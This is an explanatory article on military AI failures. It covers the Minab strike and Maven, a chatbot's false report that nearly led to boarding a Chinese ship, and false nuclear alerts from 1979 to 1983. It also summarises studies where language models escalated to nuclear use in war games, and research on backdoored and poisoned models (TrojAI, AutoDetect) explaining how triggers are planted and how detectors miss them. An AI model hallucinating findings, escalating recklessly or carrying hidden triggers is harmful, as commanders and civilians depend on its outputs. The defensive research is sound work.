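CNN's account focuses more on the commanders who passed over the warnings. It is somewhat hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's, because staff would not need Maven to discover that a record is old if another program had already flagged it. The accounts could both be right if the staff who trusted Maven never saw the warnings, or saw them and assumed that Maven had resolved them, but the published accounts don't show whether either happened.

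Bloomberg's sources also described high confidence in the military classification at every stage of review. If the record carried a warning about its age, reviewers could still have been confident, because such a warning doesn't show what has changed. They may also have seen the warning often, since CNN reported that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. If a large share of the list carried the same warning, reviewers may have stopped treating it as a reason for doubt, though this is conjecture.

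The last account concerns cuts to staff who specialised in protecting civilians. Before the war the Pentagon had reduced CENTCOM's team from ten people to one, and the team did not review the Minab site. SAN reports that officials later refilled a few of the posts. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of the cuts and of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

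That claim is too strong, because the cuts cannot explain why the record stayed wrong from 2019 onwards. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, says the no-strike list was already out of date in 2024 and that the cuts then stopped the office's work on updating it. The loss of the team still matters, because its members would have studied who lived and worked around a target, which is a separate task from checking whether the target matched its record.

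If the record had been correct, none of these failures would have led to the strike. They explain why the error went uncorrected, and the officials behind Bloomberg's account described a series of preventable lapses rather than one decisive mistake. Over-reliance on Maven probably contributed in this way, but the evidence does not support the claim that AI chose to attack a school.

The unpublished investigation could settle some of this. An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted it in April, and on 19 May CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that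 normally follows a notable strike. One US official said the independent investigation replaced it. Cohen's sources also said CENTCOM had restricted access to the interviews, which could have helped officers still planning strikes to avoid the same mistake.

### Why several reviews can miss the same error

Whether three reviews of a target are safer than one depends on what the reviewers look at. Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, 1% of the records are wrong, and each of three reviews catches 70% of errors. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the Minab investigation.

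Ten records are wrong, and each review misses 30% of them. If the reviews are independent, a miss by one reviewer does not make a miss by the next any more likely, and

Expected errors left = 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.27

Chance that at least one is left = 1 − (1 − 0.027)^10 ≈ 24%

Now suppose that all three reviewers read the same record. If they only compare each target with that record, they catch no errors, because the wrong targets match it too, and all ten stay on the list. In a milder case, each reviewer still catches 70% of errors, but all three miss the same 30%. Three wrong targets then remain on average, about 11 times as many as with independent reviews.

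Most real reviews probably fall between full independence and this milder case. Let *s* be the share of wrong records that no reviewer can detect, because the source they share hides the error. On the other wrong records the reviewers work independently and each misses a share *m*. To keep each reviewer's overall catch rate at 70%, *m* must equal (0.3 − s) / (1 − s). This gives

Expected errors left = 10 × [s + (1 − s) × m³]

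| Errors hidden from every reviewer (s) | Expected errors left after three reviews | Chance that at least one is left | Expected errors left after a fourth review of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.27 | 24% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 69% | 1.02 |
| 20% | 2.02 | 89% | 2.00 |
| 30% | 3.00 | 97% | 3.00 |

Even a small shared blind spot can account for most of the errors that get through. If no reviewer can detect 10% of the errors, about four times as many wrong targets survive as with independent reviews, even though each reviewer is as accurate as before. A fourth review of the same kind then catches almost none of the remaining errors. A check that uses a different source is far more useful. If it catches 70% of the errors the others missed, it cuts the 2.02 errors in the third row to about 0.6.

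Minab looks like a common-cause failure because the reviewers reportedly all started out believing that the site was an IRGC facility. A lawyer can correctly judge whether an IRGC naval base is a lawful target, but that judgment is useless if the building is a school. The same problem arose in 2003, when two Patriot batteries appeared to confirm each other's false missile detection.

A limited independent check might have been possible even in the short time available. If an analyst needed 30 minutes to compare each target with a recent photograph and a public map, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or 25 hours each for 20 analysts. This is a rough guess that assumes recent photographs were available. This check would still be a much smaller job than fully updating every record, which took more than a year for North Korea.

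### Using AI to re-examine the intelligence

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information and tightened its rules for refreshing targets before a strike. The new functions have found some anomalies, according to a person cited by Zee News, but no published figures show how many errors they miss.

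There is a good case for this remedy because software can check every target on a list, including the low-priority ones that analysts never reach. It can also check sources outside MIDB, which were plentiful in Minab. The school had a website, and its play area appeared on Google Earth as early as 2017. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person.

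The main objection is that Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a school and nobody changes the entry in MIDB, the warning could have no more effect than the analyst's remark in 2019. An AI that rereads the old record and the old imagery is also no more independent than the other reviewers who relied on them. Public sources carry a different risk, because an enemy could deliberately corrupt them.

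False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose that the AI catches 70% of the ten wrong records in the example above but also flags 5% of the 990 correct ones. It would then raise about 57 warnings, of which seven are real. This would help analysts greatly, because they could concentrate on 57 targets instead of 1,000. But about seven out of every eight warnings would be false, and a commander in a hurry might learn to override them. According to CNN's sources, commanders did much the same with the warnings that already existed.

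Automation bias could also get worse, because some staff trusted Maven to find bad intelligence before it had these functions, and they now have a better reason to trust it. The changes are still worth having, as long as a person must resolve each warning before approval and the correction reaches MIDB. This work takes trained people, and Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's original Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a moribund career and that even in 2017 he could barely find anyone to fill the jobs.

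## False warnings to military command, from the 1979 NORAD alert to a 2026 chatbot report

The false information in Minab was years older than the planners' software. In another case from the same war, an AI system apparently produced the false information itself. In spring 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship after an intelligence report wrongly described its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Shortly before the boarding, officials discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

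In 1979, 1980 and 1983, American and Soviet computers gave commanders false warnings of nuclear attack. Historians know far more about those alarms than about the ship, and studying them helps show which checks can stop a false warning and which only repeat it.

### The Chinese cargo ship

Almost everything public about the ship comes from CNN's 18 September 2026 investigation, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The investigation relied on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot was involved. The ship's name and the exact date are not public either, according to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*.

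The fullest retelling is Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. An analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly linked the cargo to nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

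Commanders treated the report like any other. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* notes that military aircraft were already in the air, and that two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. Officials found the error only at that point, when they went back to the underlying data.

If the chatbot did draw on secret databases, it was probably a government system, unless the analyst had pasted secret material into a commercial one. The difference may not matter much. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*.

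One source said the report "almost started a war", an opinion that nobody outside the government can test. A boarding would very likely have caused a diplomatic crisis, but China might not have responded with force. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* also repeats a claim from CNN's sources that similar errors had happened before. That claim is potentially more important, but it comes without details.

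Three Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to investigate this case and Minab, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Their letter cites press reports and adds no new evidence.

### How a missing detail can become a finding

A chatbot runs on a language model, which produces text one fragment at a time. At each step the model uses patterns learned from its training data to calculate how likely each possible fragment is to follow the text so far, and the program picks one of the likelier ones. This process doesn't require a claim to have a source, so the chatbot can produce a *hallucination*, a false statement that reads as fluently as a true one.

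Suppose a manifest lists vacuum pumps and aluminium tubes but not their purpose. Both have many ordinary uses, so a careful analyst would write "purpose unknown". But they also appear often in articles about uranium enrichment, which makes "centrifuge components" a likely continuation, especially if the user has just asked about weapons, and the model may write that instead.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common tests encourage models to guess. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Deducting a quarter of a point for each wrong answer would remove that advantage, since 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0. Newer models invent fewer details, and engineers can make a chatbot link each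 claim to a document, but a user still has to open the document to check the claim.

The second use of AI probably did more damage than the first. Readers can be suspicious of an answer they know came from a chatbot, but they assume that an analyst has weighed the sources in a standard intelligence report. Chip.pl's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026) describes this as a kind of laundering of authority. Rewriting can also remove signs of doubt, such as a "possibly" or a visible difference between what the manifest lists and what the chatbot inferred, though it is unclear whether the chatbot's original answer contained any.

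A label like the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's "machine-generated" one might have helped. The ship report apparently had none, since officials learned of AI's role only when they examined the report closely. Officials cited by Ynetnews said the US military and intelligence agencies have no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before acting on it.

The analyst's failure to catch the error fits what researchers have found about automation bias. Defense One (2026) describes a Wharton study in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on them even when they knew the answer was wrong. It also describes a Princeton study in which a chatbot's habit of agreeing with users gave them false confidence in what they already believed. If an analyst already suspects a ship, a chatbot might therefore restate that suspicion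 in more confident words. Neither study tested intelligence analysts on secret material, so automation bias is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for this analyst's failure.

### Exercise data on a live system, 1979

On 9 November 1979, warning screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian organisation that watches for missile attacks, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. Missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft and an airborne command post took off without the president, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

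The missiles were part of a simulated attack, and the exercise data had reached screens used for real warnings. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that a technician mistakenly put a training tape into a working NORAD computer, while the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* attributes the error to routine testing of an overworked computer system.

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine can take much less. The alarm ended because satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines had seen no launch. Accounts differ on the timing. The Union of Concerned Scientists says leaders had ruled out retaliation after six minutes because the satellites confirmed nothing. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after the missiles appeared.

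NORAD later opened a separate software-testing facility with no electrical connection to its main complex. This removed the cause of the false alert more reliably than warning technicians would have.

### A faulty chip, 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the US nuclear bombers, showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed missiles launched from Soviet territory. Later, the Pentagon's command centre received its own warning of submarine-launched missiles.

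Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated for the Senate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), traced the error to one chip in the equipment that formatted NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD could not see the mistake because it had no display of what it was sending.

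Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the warning was false because the satellites and radars showed no missiles, the numbers changed in a way they would not in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The officers got the satellite and radar evidence quickly because sensors that detected submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four main command posts, as well as through NORAD.

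The system still reacted more than it needed to. The Pentagon's duty officer called a conference of senior officials, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. This triggered preparations to launch the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no attack. Three days later, engineers reran the same equipment to find the fault and reproduced the false warning, and SAC again sent its crews to their aircraft.

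NORAD then changed the format of its test messages and installed a display of its own transmissions. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. GAO later reported that the chip cost 46 cents and that the eventual fixes, which also covered test procedures and facilities, cost more than $16 million.

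Investigators disagreed about the danger. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, since many more steps were required between starting an engine and attacking. GAO testified in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Hart and Goldwater were probably right about a launch, but their report raises the unanswered question of whether the same officers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first. An enemy could plant such data, and officers who had learned to dismiss strange readings might then dismiss signs of a real attack.

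The inconsistent numbers in 1980 were also a lucky clue. An exercise like the one on NORAD's screens in 1979 is meant to look like a real attack, so it offers fewer clues. A hallucination also tends to be plausible, so the reader can't rely on it to look wrong.

### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Tension was already high because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his commanders whether the warning was real.

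Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He told The Washington Post in 1999 that he had taken about five minutes to decide, and that he had doubted the warning partly because nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new. Soviet ground radars detected no missiles, but they could detect one only after it rose above the horizon, so they provided stronger evidence of a false alarm after he had decided. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

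Petrov's reasoning was sensible, but a check that depends on one officer's reasoning is fragile. A small first strike was possible, and Petrov himself said he was far from certain. Another officer could have followed the instruments.

The officers dealing with the Chinese ship probably had much more time than Petrov, since a cargo ship sailing at 14 knots covers only about 26 kilometres in an hour. Nobody has published the timetable of the boarding, but the original intelligence about the manifest existed from the start, and someone could presumably have reread it before any aircraft took off. They would have had to decide to look for it, whereas the duty officers in 1980 already had the independent evidence on a screen in front of them.

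### How much a warning should change a commander's mind

*Bayes' rule* is the formula for updating a belief when new evidence arrives. It works with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

Odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the attack is real ÷ chance of this evidence if it is not)

Hart and Goldwater counted 147 NORAD conferences about possible threats to North America in 1979 and the first half of 1980. Four false warnings in 1979 and 1980, or about two a year, were serious enough for officers to bring in more senior people. Two of these were the computer errors already described. In the other two, sensors had detected real events, a falling rocket body in one case and Soviet training launches in the other.

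Suppose a real attack comes once a century and the system detects 99% of attacks. At two serious false warnings a year, a century would contain 200 false warnings and an average of 0.99 true ones, so a given warning would have about a 0.5% chance of being true. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might be as high as 2% a week, or about one attack a year. If false warnings stayed at two a year, the chance that a warning was true would rise to about 33%. The same warning should therefore worry a commander far more during a crisis.

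If a second report comes from independent radars that confirm 95% of real attacks but only 1% of false warnings, their confirmation multiplies the odds of a real attack by 95. If the radars detect nothing, the odds shrink by a factor of about 20, since 0.05 ÷ 0.99 is about 0.05. But if the second report comes from a screen fed by the same computer, and that screen repeats every true warning and 98% of the false ones, it multiplies the odds by only 1.02. All these rates, except the two false warnings a year, are assumptions for illustration.

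| Evidence | Chance of a real attack in quiet times | Chance of a real attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One warning | 0.5% | 33% |
| The same warning on a second screen with the same source | 0.5% | 34% |
| A warning that independent radars confirm | 32% | 98% |
| A warning while the radars see nothing | 0.025% | 2% |

Even with radar confirmation, an attack reported in quiet times is more likely to be false than real. Commanders should still take such warnings seriously. SAC's decision to start the bombers' engines made sense even if a real attack was very unlikely, because the crews could switch them off again. A missile launch is irreversible and would need far stronger evidence. Boarding a foreign ship falls between the two but is much closer to a missile launch.

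The assumption of one attack per century is the weakest part of the calculation because nobody knows the true rate. If attacks were ten times rarer, the first number in the table would fall to about 0.05%. The difference between the second and third rows comes from whether the second report has its own source, not from the assumed attack rate.

The same reasoning applies to the ship. Suppose that one manifest in 10,000 conceals weapons parts and that a chatbot wrongly finds them in one harmless manifest in 1,000. In 10,000 manifests it would produce about ten false findings and at most one true one. An analyst doesn't pick ships at random, so the real odds may have been better, and during a war fought partly over Iran's nuclear programme the claim would have seemed even more likely. But reformatting the answer added no evidence, so it should not have changed the odds.

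The chatbot's mixture of public information and intercepted messages could have been just as misleading. A reader might think two sources agreed when a single model had interpreted both, which would be another common-cause failure.

### AI models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested what language models do when they make the decisions themselves, whereas nobody asked the chatbot in the ship case whether to board. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), is the best-known early study. In it, copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing each day from actions that ranged from a diplomatic visit to a nuclear strike. Each game began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack.

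All five models tested escalated at times, often abruptly, even from the neutral start, and several got into arms races. Nuclear strikes were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the safety training that companies normally add before release. The models are now long out of date, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. In 95% of the games at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear attacks were much rarer. No model surrendered or gave in completely,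 although some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, which is worrying because real warnings leave very little time to respond.

One objection is that simulated players may not act like commanders. They have no family in the target area, and their text may reflect thrillers and strategy books as much as history. The options the designer gives them also matter, because a game about a nuclear crisis invites nuclear moves. Human players escalate in war games too, so a model's escalation rate means little without a human comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) gave 214 national security experts and simulated teams the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Their choices were broadly similar, but the models could be more aggressive, and their simulated team discussions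 were unrealistically harmonious. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

The objection is right that headline numbers such as Payne's 95% do not estimate how often a real crisis would turn nuclear. The experiments are better evidence that militaries should test a model before using it as an adviser, because the advice can change abruptly with the choice of model, the instructions or a deadline. They provide much less evidence about false warnings. A useful experiment would give officers a false report, with and without a label saying that AI wrote it, and measure how many check the original data.

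### What states have agreed about nuclear control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both are political statements, not treaties with inspections, and Russia joined neither.

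The word "informing" makes the 2022 pledge considerably broader than the statement by Biden and Xi. A president who orders a launch because of a hallucinated warning has still made a human decision, which would satisfy that statement. The 2022 pledge also requires people to stay involved in the work that produces the warning. Even that may not be enough, since people were involved at every stage of the cargo ship case, including the analyst who passed on the false finding.

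In 1980, Hart and Goldwater favoured a further safeguard: separating the job of judging whether an attack was happening from the job of responding to it. A similar separation for AI would give the original data to someone who had not used the chatbot or written the report.

The Biden administration issued a more specific rule in a 2024 framework that accompanied its National Security Memorandum 25. The rule barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned readers of this. The Trump administration has revoked the memorandum, and the three senators criticised that decision in their letter requesting an investigation of the ship report.

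## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers: the TrojAI programme and tests on military image recognition

The outdated record in Minab and the false report about the cargo ship were apparently accidents. An opponent could cause such errors on purpose by poisoning a model's training data so that the model learns a backdoor. Researchers have built thousands of models with backdoors to study them, but there is very little evidence of real attacks. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that hidden triggers have not yet appeared outside research.

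### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose an army is training a model to tell military trucks from civilian cars, and its opponent wants the model to classify any truck with a yellow square on its roof as a car. The opponent pastes the square onto some pictures of trucks, labels them "car" and gets them into the training collection. When the army trains its model as usual, the training program runs each picture through the model, calculates a penalty called the *loss* by comparing the model's answer with the label, and adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce the loss.

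The attacker has two aims, as Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, a Norwegian defence research paper, explain. On clean data the model should behave like an unpoisoned one, and when the trigger is present it should give the attacker's answer. Ordinary training serves both aims, because it minimises the average loss over the whole collection:

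L(θ) = (1 − r) × average of ℓ(f(x), y) over clean examples + r × average of ℓ(f(x + τ), y\*) over poisoned examples

- θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the model. Training searches for the θ that makes L smallest.
- f(x) is the model's answer to picture x, and y is the correct label.
- τ is the trigger, so x + τ is a picture with the yellow square pasted in. The attacker's chosen label is y\*, here "car".
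- ℓ is the loss on one example.
- r is the poisoning rate, the share of examples that the attacker has altered.

The army never sees the two parts separately. It sees one average going down, as it should.

The model picks up the trigger because doing so lowers its training loss. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. Suppose that 1% of the pictures are poisoned and that the model always gives its answer a probability of 99%. The loss is then about 0.01 when the answer matches the label and about 4.6 when it doesn't. A model that ignores the square gives an answer that differs from the label on every poisoned picture, so its average loss is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 4.6, or about 0.056. A model that treats the square as an exception has an average loss of 0.01. Learning the exception therefore removes more than four-fifths of the loss, and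 it has almost no effect on clean pictures because none of them contains the square.

The army's test pictures don't contain the trigger either, so they measure only the clean part of the formula, where the poisoned model does about as well as an unpoisoned one.

Changing the labels is the crudest method, because a person who looks at a truck labelled "car" can see the mistake. In a *clean-label attack*, the attacker leaves the labels correct and subtly alters the pictures, so reviewers who check every label will find nothing wrong.

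### Altered weights and altered architecture

An attacker who can reach the finished model doesn't need to touch its training data, because researchers have worked out how to edit the model's weights (the numbers in it) directly. Reese and colleagues describe one method that treats a layer of a language model as a store of facts, finds the entry that responds to a rare word and overwrites what the model retrieves for it. A backdoor attack based on this method needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. Its triggers often worked nearly every time in models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion weights (small by today's standards), and the models' normal performance hardly changed.

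An attacker can also hide the behaviour in the model's *architecture*, the plan that determines which calculations it performs and in what order. For example, they might replace a standard step with one that reacts to the trigger. This is easier to find than altered weights, because most models follow published designs and an inspector can ask about any departure from them. An inspector can't check weights this way, since nobody knows in advance what the right numbers are.

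Poisoning requires a way to add training examples, weight editing requires access to the model file, and an architectural backdoor requires access to the code that defines the model. An intruder with access to the model file or that code could often plant ordinary malicious code as well.

### How TrojAI built its tests

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019 and started it in 2020. The programme aimed to let organisations check finished models they receive from others for backdoors, also called Trojans, before using them and without seeing the training data. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme and added the task of removing backdoors.

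Four research teams competed in a series of rounds. For each round, testers led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained new models and planted backdoors in about half of them. They published some of the models for the teams to practise on and kept the rest secret. Each team then submitted its backdoor detector as a sealed software package, and NIST ran it on the secret models without a network connection. The testers built 19,264 models in all. These included image classifiers, detectors that draw boxes around objects, game-playing agents, malware detectors and language models with up to 9 billion weights.

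The early image rounds used artificial traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, with a coloured polygon as the trigger. To make detection harder, the testers also put the polygon on other signs without changing their labels. The model then had to learn a narrow rule, such as "this sign with this polygon", so putting the polygon on other signs would not reveal the trigger. Some triggers worked only in one part of the picture. Others were colour filters over the whole image, which defeated methods that search for a small patch.

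Later backdoors caused other failures besides wrong labels. In one example, a detector found every zebra in a photograph except the one with a patch on it. Game-playing agents normally crossed a field of lava safely, but walked into the lava when they received the trigger. Some language models answered the user's question correctly and then added an advertisement for an invented product, often one relevant to the question.

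### How well the detectors worked

The teams settled on two main methods. *Weight analysis* calculates statistics of the suspect model's weights, such as their average and spread, without running the model. A second program, trained on known clean and poisoned models, uses these statistics to tell the two apart. *Trigger inversion* starts from a wrong answer and searches for a small change that makes the model give that answer on many different inputs. If the search finds a suspiciously small and reliable change, the model probably has a backdoor.

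NIST's main score was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the scores Reese and colleagues list for weight analysis and the best they list for trigger inversion.

| Models in the round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
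|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2020–21 | not listed | 0.91–0.93 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, 2023 (two rounds) | 0.99 and 0.95 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, 2024 | not listed | 1.00 |

Weight analysis is fast, taking about ten minutes for some entire rounds, but it tends to become less effective as models grow, because the backdoor in a large model can be spread over many tiny changes. Trigger inversion is less affected by model size but needs far more computing.

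The perfect score on language models is less impressive than it looks because the secret test set held only 12 models, and their backdoors produced fixed phrases. The winning team exploited the fixed phrases by searching for them instead of the triggers. A model that has memorised a sentence will continue it almost automatically from the first word, so the detector tried each word in the vocabulary as a starting point and looked for a sentence that the model completed with unusually high confidence. A backdoor with a more flexible effect, like the improvised advertisements, gives this method much less to search for. Reese and colleagues still call large language models an unsolved security problem.

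Backdoors that work less reliably can also be harder to detect. Every trigger in that round worked at least 95% of the time. The testers later tried the four detectors with perfect scores on another 12 language models, whose triggers worked less often. Results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An attacker might accept a trigger that works four times out of five if it makes the backdoor much harder to find. In an earlier round on question-answering models, however, weaker triggers lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05, so the problem may depend on the kind of model.

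The detectors also generalised badly. When the testers ran detectors from three image rounds on the models from all three, some teams' detectors did poorly even on their own round. Those that did well there usually did worse on the other rounds, although one team's later entries generalised better. This matters because a real attacker won't supply sample models for developing a detector.

False alarms were a constant problem. Clean models can learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector may flag a patch of green because it works just like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans". They are still worth finding for a military user, since an enemy could exploit an accidental weakness as easily as a planted one, but they make it hard to accuse a supplier of sabotage.

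Half of the test models were poisoned, surely a far higher share than a buyer would meet in practice. If a detector caught 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones, nine out of ten of its warnings would be right in a TrojAI round. If only one model in 1,000 were poisoned, fewer than one in 100 of its warnings would be right.

### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away a suspect model is the safest response, but a large model may have cost too much for that. TrojAI therefore scored attempts at repair with a measure called fidelity:

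Fidelity = share of the attack's success removed × share of normal accuracy kept

If a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 100% to 10% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, the repair's fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The measure has to include accuracy as well as trigger removal, because an engineer can remove any backdoor by ruining the model.

The best method for image classifiers scored 0.94 or 0.97 (Reese and colleagues give both figures). It compares the model's internal activity on each new image with its activity on 300 clean reference images, then corrects whatever looks abnormal. With this method, triggers still worked about 7% of the time. Simply deleting suspicious weights scored 0.52.

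Language models were much harder to repair. The best entry scored about 0.52, and the sample program that NIST gave the teams as a template scored about 0.45. Even these scores overstate how well the methods worked, because some of the models were clean and automatically received full marks for the attack part of the score. No method could guarantee that the backdoor was gone, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to check.

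### Poisoning a detector of military vehicles

TrojAI's image models mostly recognised traffic signs and everyday objects. In *AutoDetect*, a 2025 study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues tried the same kind of attack on models that recognise military vehicles. Few suitable pictures are public, so they assembled their own collection of 1,456 images, most taken from the ground, showing 2,438 civilian cars, military trucks and tanks.

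The team used an existing attack called BadDet, which pastes a small colourful patch into a share of the training images and changes the labels in those images to one target class, here "military truck". If the attack works, the trained detector will classify any vehicle as a military truck when the patch is in the picture. The team tried patches from 10 to 50 pixels wide on images 320 pixels wide, with two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors.

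The table shows the best attack at each poisoning rate. The F1 score measures accuracy on clean images. Missed and false identifications both lower it, and a perfect score is 100. Without poisoning, the two detectors scored 94.2 and 94.9.

| Detector | Images poisoned | Best attack success | F1 on clean images in that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 80.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 71.5 |
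| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 87.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 79.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 69.1 |

This attack would be hard to keep secret. To make the patch work about half the time, the attacker had to corrupt 40% of the collection, which made the detector so inaccurate that any competent tester would notice. It also isn't clear that the patch caused the errors, because the poisoned detectors mistook clean vehicles for military trucks about as often as they did patched ones, and sometimes more often. With so many wrong labels, the model had probably learned to apply the "military truck" label too readily, rather than only when the patch was present.

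BadDet did better on larger public collections of everyday photographs, where its inventors reached success rates of 48.5% and 75.7% at a 30% poisoning rate. Tests on the small military collection may therefore understate the danger. Liezenga and colleagues also point out that attacks on simpler image classifiers need far less poisoned data, and that such methods may eventually work on object detectors.

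### The AutoDetect method and its blind spot

The team then built a tool to find the poisoned images before training. AutoDetect relies on an *autoencoder*, a model that compresses a picture and tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds roads and trees fairly well but makes larger errors on an unusual patch. The tool works in four steps:

1. It rebuilds the image and measures the error at each pixel.
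2. It averages the error over every 25-by-25-pixel square.
3. It takes the worst square in the image.
4. It flags the image if that error is unusually high compared with squares from images known to be clean.

AutoDetect scored an AUC of 0.941 on the military images. The best existing method the team tried on them scored 0.902 and needs much more computing. Another, borrowed from factory inspection, scored 0.538, barely better than guessing. AutoDetect also needs little preparation. Its autoencoder learned from public photographs, and 99 hand-checked military images were enough to set the comparison in step 4.

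The detection method does not reliably detect small patches. On a large public collection it scored 0.503 on 10-pixel patches, no better than chance, and using smaller squares raised this only to 0.632. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches can poison a model well enough to matter, but their most successful attack on YOLOv10 at the 30% rate used a 10-pixel patch. That result is an outlier and could be due to chance, but an attacker would try small patches if larger ones were easy to detect.

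The researchers added all their patches to the images digitally, so nobody knows how well AutoDetect would work on photographs of a painted panel in rain or shadow. They also didn't test whether removing the flagged images and retraining produces a safe detector.

### The 250-document experiment

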